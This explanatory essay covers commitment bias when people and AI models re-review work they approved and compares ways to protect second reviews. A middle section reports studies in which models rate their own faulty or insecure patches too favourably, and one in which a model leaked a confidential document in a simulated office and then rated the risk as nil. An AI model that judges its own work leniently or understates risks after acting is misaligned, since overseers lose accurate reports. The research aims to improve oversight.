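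People revised their verdicts most easily when they had nothing to lose by it and no mistake of their own to admit. But reviewers in the peer-review trial also had clear evidence, while all three conditions were reversed in much of the banking evidence and at the start of the Mayfield case, so we can't tell from this comparison which condition matters most. The FBI changed its position within days of getting Daoud's prints, even though it had more to lose by then than ever, which suggests that clear evidence can overcome a strong reason to hold out.

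Like the loan officer, the engineer who approved the refund function is responsible for an approval that is on record. But a failed test on one discounted order is as clear as the working graph in the trial, and repairing a function is much easier than releasing a terrorism suspect. Most disputes about ordinary AI-written code should therefore be easier to settle than the Mayfield case was. An approved argument that a new model is safe is more like a doubtful loan. Evidence against it tends to be ambiguous, reversing the approval could delay a product that many people are waiting for, and the person who reports the problem may suffer for it.

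Records from some kinds of AI review may also make reviewers look more stubborn than they are. Suppose 100 engineers receive a correct critique of code they approved. Eighty accept it at once and repair the code without a formal review. The other 20 dispute it, which opens a formal second review, and 15 of them still uphold their approval. The company's records of formal reviews will show that engineers rejected correct critiques 75% of the time, although only 15% of all the engineers did. To avoid this, the company would have to count every critique when it arrives, whether or not the engineer later disputes it.

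## Whether AI reviewers favour work they have already accepted

An AI model has no loan portfolio or standing among colleagues to protect, so it lacks some of the reasons people have for defending an approval. A company can also have the model review the refund function again in a new conversation that contains no trace of the first review. Unlike an engineer, the model then starts over with exactly the same abilities and no knowledge of its earlier approval.

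In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the same work in different contexts. The models wrote patches (small changes to code) for real software problems and then rated how correct the patches were. A model rated its patch either in the same response in which it wrote it, or when the user asked for a rating in the next turn. For comparison, a user presented the same patch in a new conversation.

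Software tests showed which patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The bias raised ratings of faulty patches, which a second review most needs to catch, more than ratings of working ones.

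The models also underrated risks. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Large shifts towards a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer. All ten models showed some bias, though not on every task.

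Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated a patch did not consistently help.

The bias also mostly disappeared when the patch came from a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's good and bad patches equally well (0.99) whether they appeared in a new conversation or as its own previous turn. A company that tests its AI reviewer only on stock examples could miss this bias.

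This result leaves some doubt about whether the bias would affect an AI reviewer in the engineer's position, because the engineer approved the refund function but didn't write it. The test most similar to an approval used multiple-choice questions. Models rated every answer, picked one and rated them all again. They tended to favour the answer they had picked, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with code. None of the models approved another agent's work and then read a critique of it.

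### Explaining a choice

Models can also become biased towards an option just because a prompt describes it as chosen. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, gave 19 models descriptions of two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics assigned at random. One AI agent picked a candidate. A second agent learned of the choice and interpreted the neutral characteristics, and GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5. Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral characteristics as unfavourable, while most interpreted the chosen candidate's as favourable or roughly neutral.

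The researchers then changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you". The gap between the chosen and rejected candidates widened from 3.9 points to 5.8, so most of it existed before the prompt attributed the choice to the model. Some of the gap may not depend on the choice at all, because a candidate with more appealing strengths might get a more generous reading anyway. The researchers could have measured how much by including an evaluator who didn't know of any choice.

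It is unclear why attributing the choice to the model mattered here, when attributing a patch to it hardly did. One possible reason is that the models were older. Another is that a neutral characteristic has no correct interpretation, so a small change of wording may have more influence than it would on a patch that either works or doesn't.

For comparison, 284 people chose between candidates and interpreted the same kinds of characteristics, and their gap was 4.3 points. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that many of the models were less biased than people. But the people had made the choice themselves, whereas the model's evaluating agent had only read about a choice. When the prompt included "by you", the models' gap was larger than the people's.

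### A model in Staw's experiment

Barkett and colleagues ran the Adams & Smith case on OpenAI's o4-mini 500 times in each condition. The table compares how much of the $20 million Staw's students and the model gave, on average, to the division chosen the first time.

| | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first choice, bad results | $13.07 million | $4.65 million |
| Inherited the choice, bad results | $9.43 million | $5.18 million |
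| Made the first choice, good results | $9.18 million | $14.41 million |
| Inherited the choice, good results | $8.35 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money towards whichever division was doing well, and was slightly harder on a failing division if it had chosen that division itself. As an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

The model may have recognised the experiment, since Staw's study is famous and the prompts kept the original case's dates, 1967 and 1972. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that this can greatly affect a model's answers. In an adaptation of a classic conformity experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120B never followed a majority that gave an obviously wrong answer, but when the prompt named the experiment, it followed the majority 83% of the time.

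Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of o4-mini discuss the second investment for three rounds. The pairs escalated in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. These figures need checking, because they also report the same two percentages as the average share of the money given to the consumer division in each condition, with an overall average of 48.7%. With about 250 trials in each condition, the overall average should be about 73%. Every pair was responsible for the original choice, so we can't tell whether pairs that had inherited it would have behaved differently.

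In a final experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, and he faced a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no comparison group, so this could be escalation, or the model could have been acting out a character with obvious personal reasons to save the division.

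### Money already spent and searches that lead nowhere

Newer tests of sunk costs in language models mostly find small effects or none. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B descriptions of projects with and without earlier spending, under twelve sets of conditions. The rate at which the model chose to continue never differed by more than 1.9 percentage points between the two, compared with about 35 points in people. But Bose told the model outright that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, so it had little to decide. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible effects in eight models.

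Earlier spending can affect a model's probabilities without changing its yes-or-no answers. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities instead of text. In all 2,000 responses, Jev refused to invest. But in the original version of the task, earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%, which multiplies the odds by at least six. If the odds shifted as much when the model was undecided, which nobody has tested, 50% would become at least 86%.

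Some models persist with their goals more than others. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck with their goals about as much as people did, while persistence in other models ranged from very low to very high.

Unsuccessful work can also make an agent less likely to change course. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a record of ten fruitless searches and let them continue. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a more productive line of search with this record than with an equally long record of unrelated searches. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5.

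When the researchers described the same searches as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in switching. This looks more like anchoring on earlier work than commitment to it. But the descriptions changed only the stated author, which also had little effect on ratings of patches. The experiment could therefore have missed a bias that depends on the model having done the work itself.

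### Independence without competence

A fresh reviewer may still be unable to tell good work from bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

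The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost none of the models did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test is better for showing that models score lower than experts than for ranking the models. The labels are also opinions, so a model that disagrees with them could be right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

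Like AUROC, the score in TASTE measures how often a reviewer puts a pair in the right order. GPT-5 scored 89% on its own patches even when its bias was strongest, while Fable 5 scored 60% on research proposals, where it had no earlier verdict to defend. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but they show that a biased reviewer can be useful where it is competent, and that removing bias does little to help a reviewer that can barely judge the work.

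Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that an approved argument for a new model's safety is sound. An independent reviewer who is right 60% of the time, whether the argument is sound or not, rejects it. The engineer's confidence should fall only to 73%. If the reviewer were right 77% of the time, it should fall to 54%. An engineer who kept the approval after a rejection from the 60% accurate reviewer would not be showing commitment bias.

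### What a new conversation leaves in place

Khullar and colleagues say that developers can largely avoid the bias they found by moving the work into a new conversation. That removes the model's earlier turns, but the user can still repeat the earlier verdict. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, a user named a wrong answer, added that they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. This reduced accuracy in six of nine models, by 15 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, largely because its searches found less of the evidence against the user's answer. The researchers detected no loss for Claude Opus 5. An engineer who opens a new conversation with "I approved this function, can you check it?" may therefore get a less independent review than one who only supplies the code.

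A new conversation also doesn't change the model, so one that gets discounts wrong will probably miss the refund fault again. A different model might catch it, but only if it has different weaknesses. For example, small models that judged debates often favoured whichever argument came first, so replacing one with another might have changed little. A different model can also be biased towards the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* cites a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, which found that models favour text from related models as well as their own.

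Starting again can also discard something important from the first review. The model may have found, for example, that another part of the shop's software already subtracts the discount. A fresh reviewer given only the function and the colleague's critique would lack that information and could withdraw a correct approval.

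## Ways to protect the second review and how well they have been tested

The most direct way to keep commitment bias out of a second review is to give the critique to someone who did not approve the work. A colleague from another team has no approval to defend when deciding whether the refund function overpays. But the colleague, like an AI model in a new conversation, may lack context, such as the fact that other software subtracts the discount first.

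### Giving the critique to somebody else

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways to get senior managers to drop a failing new product. Between 45% and 100% of the managers, depending on the condition, kept the product on the market. All 20 academic experts who were given the later financial figures chose to drop it. Bringing in a new decision maker was one of the two remedies that worked best. Giving managers better information did little.

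Other tests of a new decision maker are less favourable. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) studied a working organisation and found only conditional support for separating the first decision from the later one. In their 2022 replication of Staw's study, which FORRT records as mixed, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt also examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

A new decision maker may also bring a favourable opinion of the work. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) had business students and managers consider launching an improved valve for trucks. Some decided themselves and expected the decision to help their careers. Others gave anonymous opinions to a boss who decided, and then supposedly worked on something else for two years. Everyone then learned that the valve was selling badly because of an unfixable production problem, and that selling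 the equipment would earn more than carrying on. Unlike the Adams & Smith case, this decision had a right answer, which was to stop, but 68 of 130 participants (52%) chose to carry on.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people carried on because they gave too much weight to their early optimism, and that people could do this without having made the first decision. If so, a colleague who has heard the refund function praised for weeks is a poor choice of reviewer, even if they never approved it.

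The results still leave room for commitment, because the experiment was too small to show that making the first decision had no effect of its own. The odds of carrying on were 2.3 times as high for people who had made that decision. When the researchers accounted for what participants believed after the bad news, the figure was still 2.2, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 6.2.

New reviewers can also take on the first reviewer's commitment. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students took over the Adams & Smith case from a person who had chosen the failing division. Those told to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings gave the division more money than those told to stay objective, by 0.58 standard deviations. In another experiment, students who had imagined a manager's day from his point of view were more generous to a poorly performing employee he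 had hired. In the third experiment, which had only 33 participants, all economics students, those who had just written about working with other people put more into a stranger's failing choice than those who had written about working alone.

These experiments are small, so the true effects may be weaker, but they suggest a way to brief a new reviewer. The engineer can hand over facts, such as a list of the orders tested and where other software handles discounts, without explaining how reasonable the approval seemed at the time.

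Whether to replace the engineer also depends on how often critiques are right. Suppose the engineer accepts only 50% of correct critiques but rejects 90% of mistaken ones because they know the software well. A fresh reviewer accepts 70% of correct critiques and rejects 70% of mistaken ones. The table shows how often each would reach the right verdict.

| Share of critiques that are correct | Engineer | Fresh reviewer |
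|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 70% |

A team that receives many careless AI-written critiques might do better to have the engineer who approved the code handle them, unless leaving a fault in place does far more harm than repairing sound code. If most critiques come from failed tests or customer complaints, a fresh reviewer is the better choice.

### Hiding the first verdict and rotating reviewers

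Forensic laboratories sometimes use blind verification, in which a second examiner compares the fingerprints without knowing what the first concluded. This addresses anchoring and the wish to agree with a colleague. It might have helped in the Mayfield case, where the court's expert knew the FBI's conclusion and repeated its mistake.

A second examiner can easily guess a hidden verdict if the laboratory sends only matches for verification. Code review has the same problem. If engineers are only asked to re-review functions that somebody has approved, removing the word "approved" from the top of the file doesn't hide the first verdict. The team would also have to include functions that the first reviewer rejected, which means spending review time on code that nobody plans to use.

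Auditing relies on rotation. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, and EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten. A new auditor has no earlier opinion of the accounts to defend, but has to learn how the company works and may miss things a predecessor would have noticed.

Rotation can improve judgments even before a handover happens. The Argentine loan officers rated firms more accurately when a handover was near, including firms that they ended up keeping. A software team could copy this by passing a random tenth of approved functions to another engineer every month. Reviewers would know that someone might soon check any of their approvals, and most of the code would stay with people who understand it. This should work best on engineers who suspect a fault and have kept quiet. It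 can help those who sincerely believe the function is sound only if the prospect of a check makes them look again.

### Considering the opposite

If nobody else is available, the engineer can try considering the opposite of what they believe when judging the critique. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that many biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. In two experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. One experiment examined how people weigh new evidence about social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

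The engineer could imagine that the colleague had spent the same time reading the same code but reported that it handles discounts correctly. If the engineer would have accepted that report, the colleague's reading was thorough enough, and the engineer has no reason to dismiss the critique as superficial. This exercise takes a few minutes and addresses how the engineer weighs evidence. Schultze and colleagues found bias in that weighing among people who had already looked at both sides.

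Lord and colleagues studied confirmation bias in people who held opinions, so their result doesn't establish that the method works on people who have approved something. The exercise could also lead an engineer who is right about the function to accept a mistaken critique.

A general instruction to think harder seems to achieve less. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises a 1992 study in which Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation. One of these, having people write a detailed outline of the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding, did not reduce the amount they put into a failing course of action.

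Pala and colleagues tested more specific help. Students read that they had long supported a supermarket's discounting strategy, then learned that it was going badly and chose how much of €1 million to invest in it. Students who received no help invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important factors and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another. Only the diagram's effect was clearly larger than chance would explain, and the diagram did not do clearly better than the list.

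These averages cover only 116 of the 168 students, and nobody knows what the right investment was. All the students had supposedly backed the strategy, so the diagram may simply have made the business look worse, as it might have to people who had not backed it. For the refund function, a diagram could connect the discount on an order to the price of each item, the refund and the revenue report. The engineer might then notice that no test covered the link between the discount and the item prices. If the AI agent that wrote the function also draws the diagram, it may leave out that link there too.

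Review software could include such prompts. *Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes several designed for a mock-up of a code review tool. One was a form for describing a problem, explaining why it matters and suggesting solutions. It had three empty fields for these, to encourage reviewers to consider alternative solutions, but the people who tried it gave only one. A later version let reviewers ask an expert for feedback, but most didn't, and most worried about annoying their colleagues.

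Jetzen and colleagues tested whether the tools were easy to use, and left their effect on bias for later work. Only eight people took part, three in the early tests and five in the last one. Still, nobody used the expert button, which suggests that teams may not be able to rely on engineers to request a second reviewer when they feel biased. Assigning one automatically would remove the need to ask.

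### Deciding in advance what would reverse the approval

When approving the work, the engineer could write down what would make them withdraw the approval. They have not yet seen a critique at that point, so they have little reason to set a standard that no critique could meet. Simonson and Staw found that people who had set minimum targets later put less money into a failing course of action.

A stopping rule seems to work better when someone else sets it. In the 1997 experiments with senior managers, a rule fixed for the managers in advance was one of the two most effective remedies, while rules that managers set for themselves did not greatly reduce the bias. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some managers ignored their own rules when the time came to apply them.

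An automatic test is harder to ignore. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where work can go ahead despite a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. For the engineer, the gate could be a test that disables the refund function if the function fails. The engineer could still argue for restoring the function, but would have to act to do so.

Whoever writes a rule also has to anticipate the fault. Suppose the engineer's rule is that total refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid. In the earlier example, the customer paid $45 for three items and the function refunds $20 for each. If the customer returns one item or two, the refunds come to $20 or $40 and the rule allows them. It catches the fault only when the customer returns all three and the total reaches $60. Someone who had thought of checking single items on discounted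 orders would probably have found the fault in the first review.

Pala and colleagues object that a fixed stopping condition discourages people from finding out why something is failing. For example, a refund above the price paid might be a deliberate goodwill payment. The rule could require an investigation by someone else instead of a permanent withdrawal, but there would be more false alarms to look into.

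A related idea is to treat the first approval as provisional. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the information for some people's first decision as a real option, an investment that leaves room to stop or continue after a particular event. When the event turned out badly, those who had made the first decision saw the news as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. Boulding and colleagues conclude that keeping the same decision maker is better in these conditions.

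This is the best evidence against routinely replacing the first reviewer. An engineer who approves the function "until we have checked the first 50 discounted refunds" has a reason to look at those refunds, and can withdraw the approval without contradicting it. This kind of approval needs an event that someone can name in advance and will certainly check. There is often no such event when the approved work is an argument that a new AI model is safe, because the failures people fear may be rare or hard to see.

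### Accountability for the process

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) define accountability as the expectation that others will evaluate one's decisions and want reasons for them. A manager can hold the engineer accountable for the outcome, by asking whether the approval turned out to be right, or for the process, by asking whether the engineer ran the orders mentioned in the critique and recorded the results. Process accountability should give the engineer less reason to defend a mistake, because an engineer who withdraws an approval after a careful check has done well.

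Simonson and Staw found that accountability for the process reduced escalation, while accountability for the outcome tended to increase it. People also escalated less when the researchers eased their worries about having to justify themselves. These results have strongly influenced advice to organisations, but they may not be reliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as a failure. The team found no effect when they followed the original procedure as closely as they could, or when they tried again with stronger accountability.

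*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* gives a possible reason for conflicting results. It argues that accountability for the process makes people search for information more fairly, but that this takes time and should have more effect late in a failing project. An engineer with ten minutes to answer a critique might then gain nothing from this accountability.

The task may matter as well. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Holding people accountable for their process improved judgments when each clue counted separately, but lost its advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. The refund fault involves this kind of dependence, because the item price and the order discount cause a problem only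 when the function has to combine them.

Accountability for the process can also lead engineers to document the steps without reviewing carefully. An engineer can rerun 40 full-price orders, record every result and still miss the point of the critique. If only formal reviews attract a manager's attention, engineers might settle critiques informally, much as the monitored lenders avoided downgrading borrowers.

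### Answering before the AI does

Reviewers can also form their own view before seeing the AI's. The engineer could work out how refunds on discounted orders should behave before opening the agent's code, which would make them less likely to accept a fluent explanation instead of checking the code. But reviewers may also become committed to an answer they recorded early.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of advice in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. They knew the system could be wrong but not how often.

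In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half, which they did in only 27% of cases. When the AI was right, people were slightly less accurate if they had to ask for the advice than if they saw it immediately. When the AI was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate if they had to ask, although this could be chance. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

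In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score were less likely to follow the advice, apparently because they already doubted it. When the advice was right, they did worse than those who had not asked.

The last experiment is the most relevant to commitment because, in one condition, 86 people had to record their own answer first. They saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. In another condition, they saw the AI's advice from the start. The table gives the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published percentages.

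| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Final answer, after hearing of any disagreement | 4.3% | 37.6% |
| Only answer, with advice from the start | 6.0% | 28.3% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that people who have already answered are less willing to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. That describes the cases in which these people saw the AI's advice, but they saw it only when they had just disagreed with it. They would naturally follow it less often than a group that included everyone. Across all the pairs, as Kokje and colleagues acknowledge, people who answered first agreed with the AI more often in the end.

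Answering first therefore gave little protection from bad advice in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly better if they had seen its advice from the start. About a quarter of first answers contained the same mistake as the AI's, so there was no disagreement to make people look again. People also gave up 16% of their correct first answers when the AI contradicted them. In the refund example, if the engineer and the agent both overlooked discounts, their answers would agree, and a system that flags only disagreements would not flag the mistake.

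The results don't show whether people became committed to the answers they recorded. When the AI correctly disagreed, people kept 41% of their wrong answers. They may have kept some out of commitment and others because the faces honestly looked different to them. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a comparison group that studied the faces for as long without recording an answer, then saw the same advice. The AI was also wrong on only three of the pairs each participant saw in each condition.

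A compromise is to record an expected result rather than a verdict. Before reading the code, the engineer could write down that one item from the $45 order should earn a refund of $15. The engineer can then check the agent's function against that figure without having approved anything yet. If the engineer writes $20 by mistake, though, the figure will match the faulty function's output and may make a later critique harder to believe.

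### Opposing arguments, votes and planted faults

Another option is to show the engineer arguments on both sides, though this may protect correct approvals more than it exposes mistaken ones. Compared with consultancy, in which an AI argues for only one side, debate led people to abandon fewer correct judgments but hardly changed how often they corrected wrong ones. Having fresh reviewers vote independently would keep them from copying one another, but a majority vote makes matters worse when most of them misunderstand discounts.

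Planting known faults lets an organisation measure its reviewers' judgment, though it does not correct it. Suppose a team plants 50 faults in its code and reviewers find 30 of them, or 60%. If the same reviewers find 30 real faults, the team can estimate that there were about 50 real ones and that 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If real faults are harder to find and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were 100, and 70 remain.

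Ordinary samples contain too few defects to measure detection rates precisely. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a typical sample of 100 contains two. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 defects, one miss changes it by only 2.5 points, but reviewers who see that many defects may become more alert than usual.

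To test the second review, the team would plant faults before the first one and record which ones reviewers approve. Some days later, it would send the approvers a correct critique and count how many withdraw their approval. It would also have to send mistaken critiques of sound functions, or engineers would soon learn that every critique is right. The planted code must never reach customers. Engineers who discover the scheme may resent it, so the team should tell them about the tests in advance.

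### What the law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires few of these protections. Besides its provision on automation bias, Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act's strictest provision covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This resembles blind verification, but the Act does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion.

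Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no rule about reviewers who return to their own approvals. A company could teach its staff about automation bias, give them the power to reverse any output, and still send every complaint to the person who approved the output. The Act allows a company to use a fresh reviewer, but the company has to write that policy itself. The refund function would probably not count as a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not apply to it anyway.

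### A trial that counts both kinds of mistake

None of these experiments tested a countermeasure on people who had approved AI work and later received a critique of it. The three-group design could test one. One group of programmers would review a function, while the other two would spend the same time summarizing what it does. A week later, everyone would receive the same critique. One of the summary groups would also learn that a colleague had approved the function and see which tests that colleague had run, while the other would see no verdict.

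Half of each group would have a faulty function and a correct critique, and the other half a sound function and an equally convincing but mistaken critique. Suppose 60% of people who know that a colleague approved the function accept the correct critique, compared with 50% of those who approved it themselves. If 20% of both groups accept the mistaken critique, the approvers reach the right verdict 65% of the time and the others 70%. But if only 10% of approvers accept the mistaken critique, both groups are right 70% of the time, and the approvers' stubbornness has not made them less accurate overall. A trial with only faulty functions could not distinguish these cases.

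The number of participants depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in corrections from 60% to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 judgments.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results vary by luck. The last term is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgments. With three groups and two kinds of function, the trial needs 2,310 people if each judges one critique.

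The study needs more judgments if some people in the first group reject the function at the start. The researchers must keep these people in the analysis, although they have no approval to defend. If they make up 10% of the group and respond to the critique as the colleagues do, the difference shrinks from 10 points to 9, and each group needs about 475 judgments.

Asking each person for several judgments means recruiting fewer people, but each extra judgment adds less information than one from a new person. Someone who trusts AI code will tend to reject many critiques, so their tenth answer is partly predictable from the first nine. If each person judges m critiques and the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten critiques each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so each group needs 1,078 judgments,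 which 108 people can provide. The critiques should cover many different functions, because if everyone judged the same ten, the results could reflect peculiarities of those ten.

Testing whether a countermeasure reduces commitment bias specifically is much harder. Suppose written reversal criteria raise the correction rate among approvers from 50% to 55% and leave the rate among non-approvers at 60%, which halves the gap. Detecting that 5-point change in the gap takes about 3,070 judgments in each of four groups. A team that only wants better second reviews can run a smaller test on approvers alone. If the criteria raise their correction rate from 50% to 60%, two groups of 385 judgments are enough to detect the improvement. The same number of judgments on sound functions would be enough to detect any large increase in harmful reversals.
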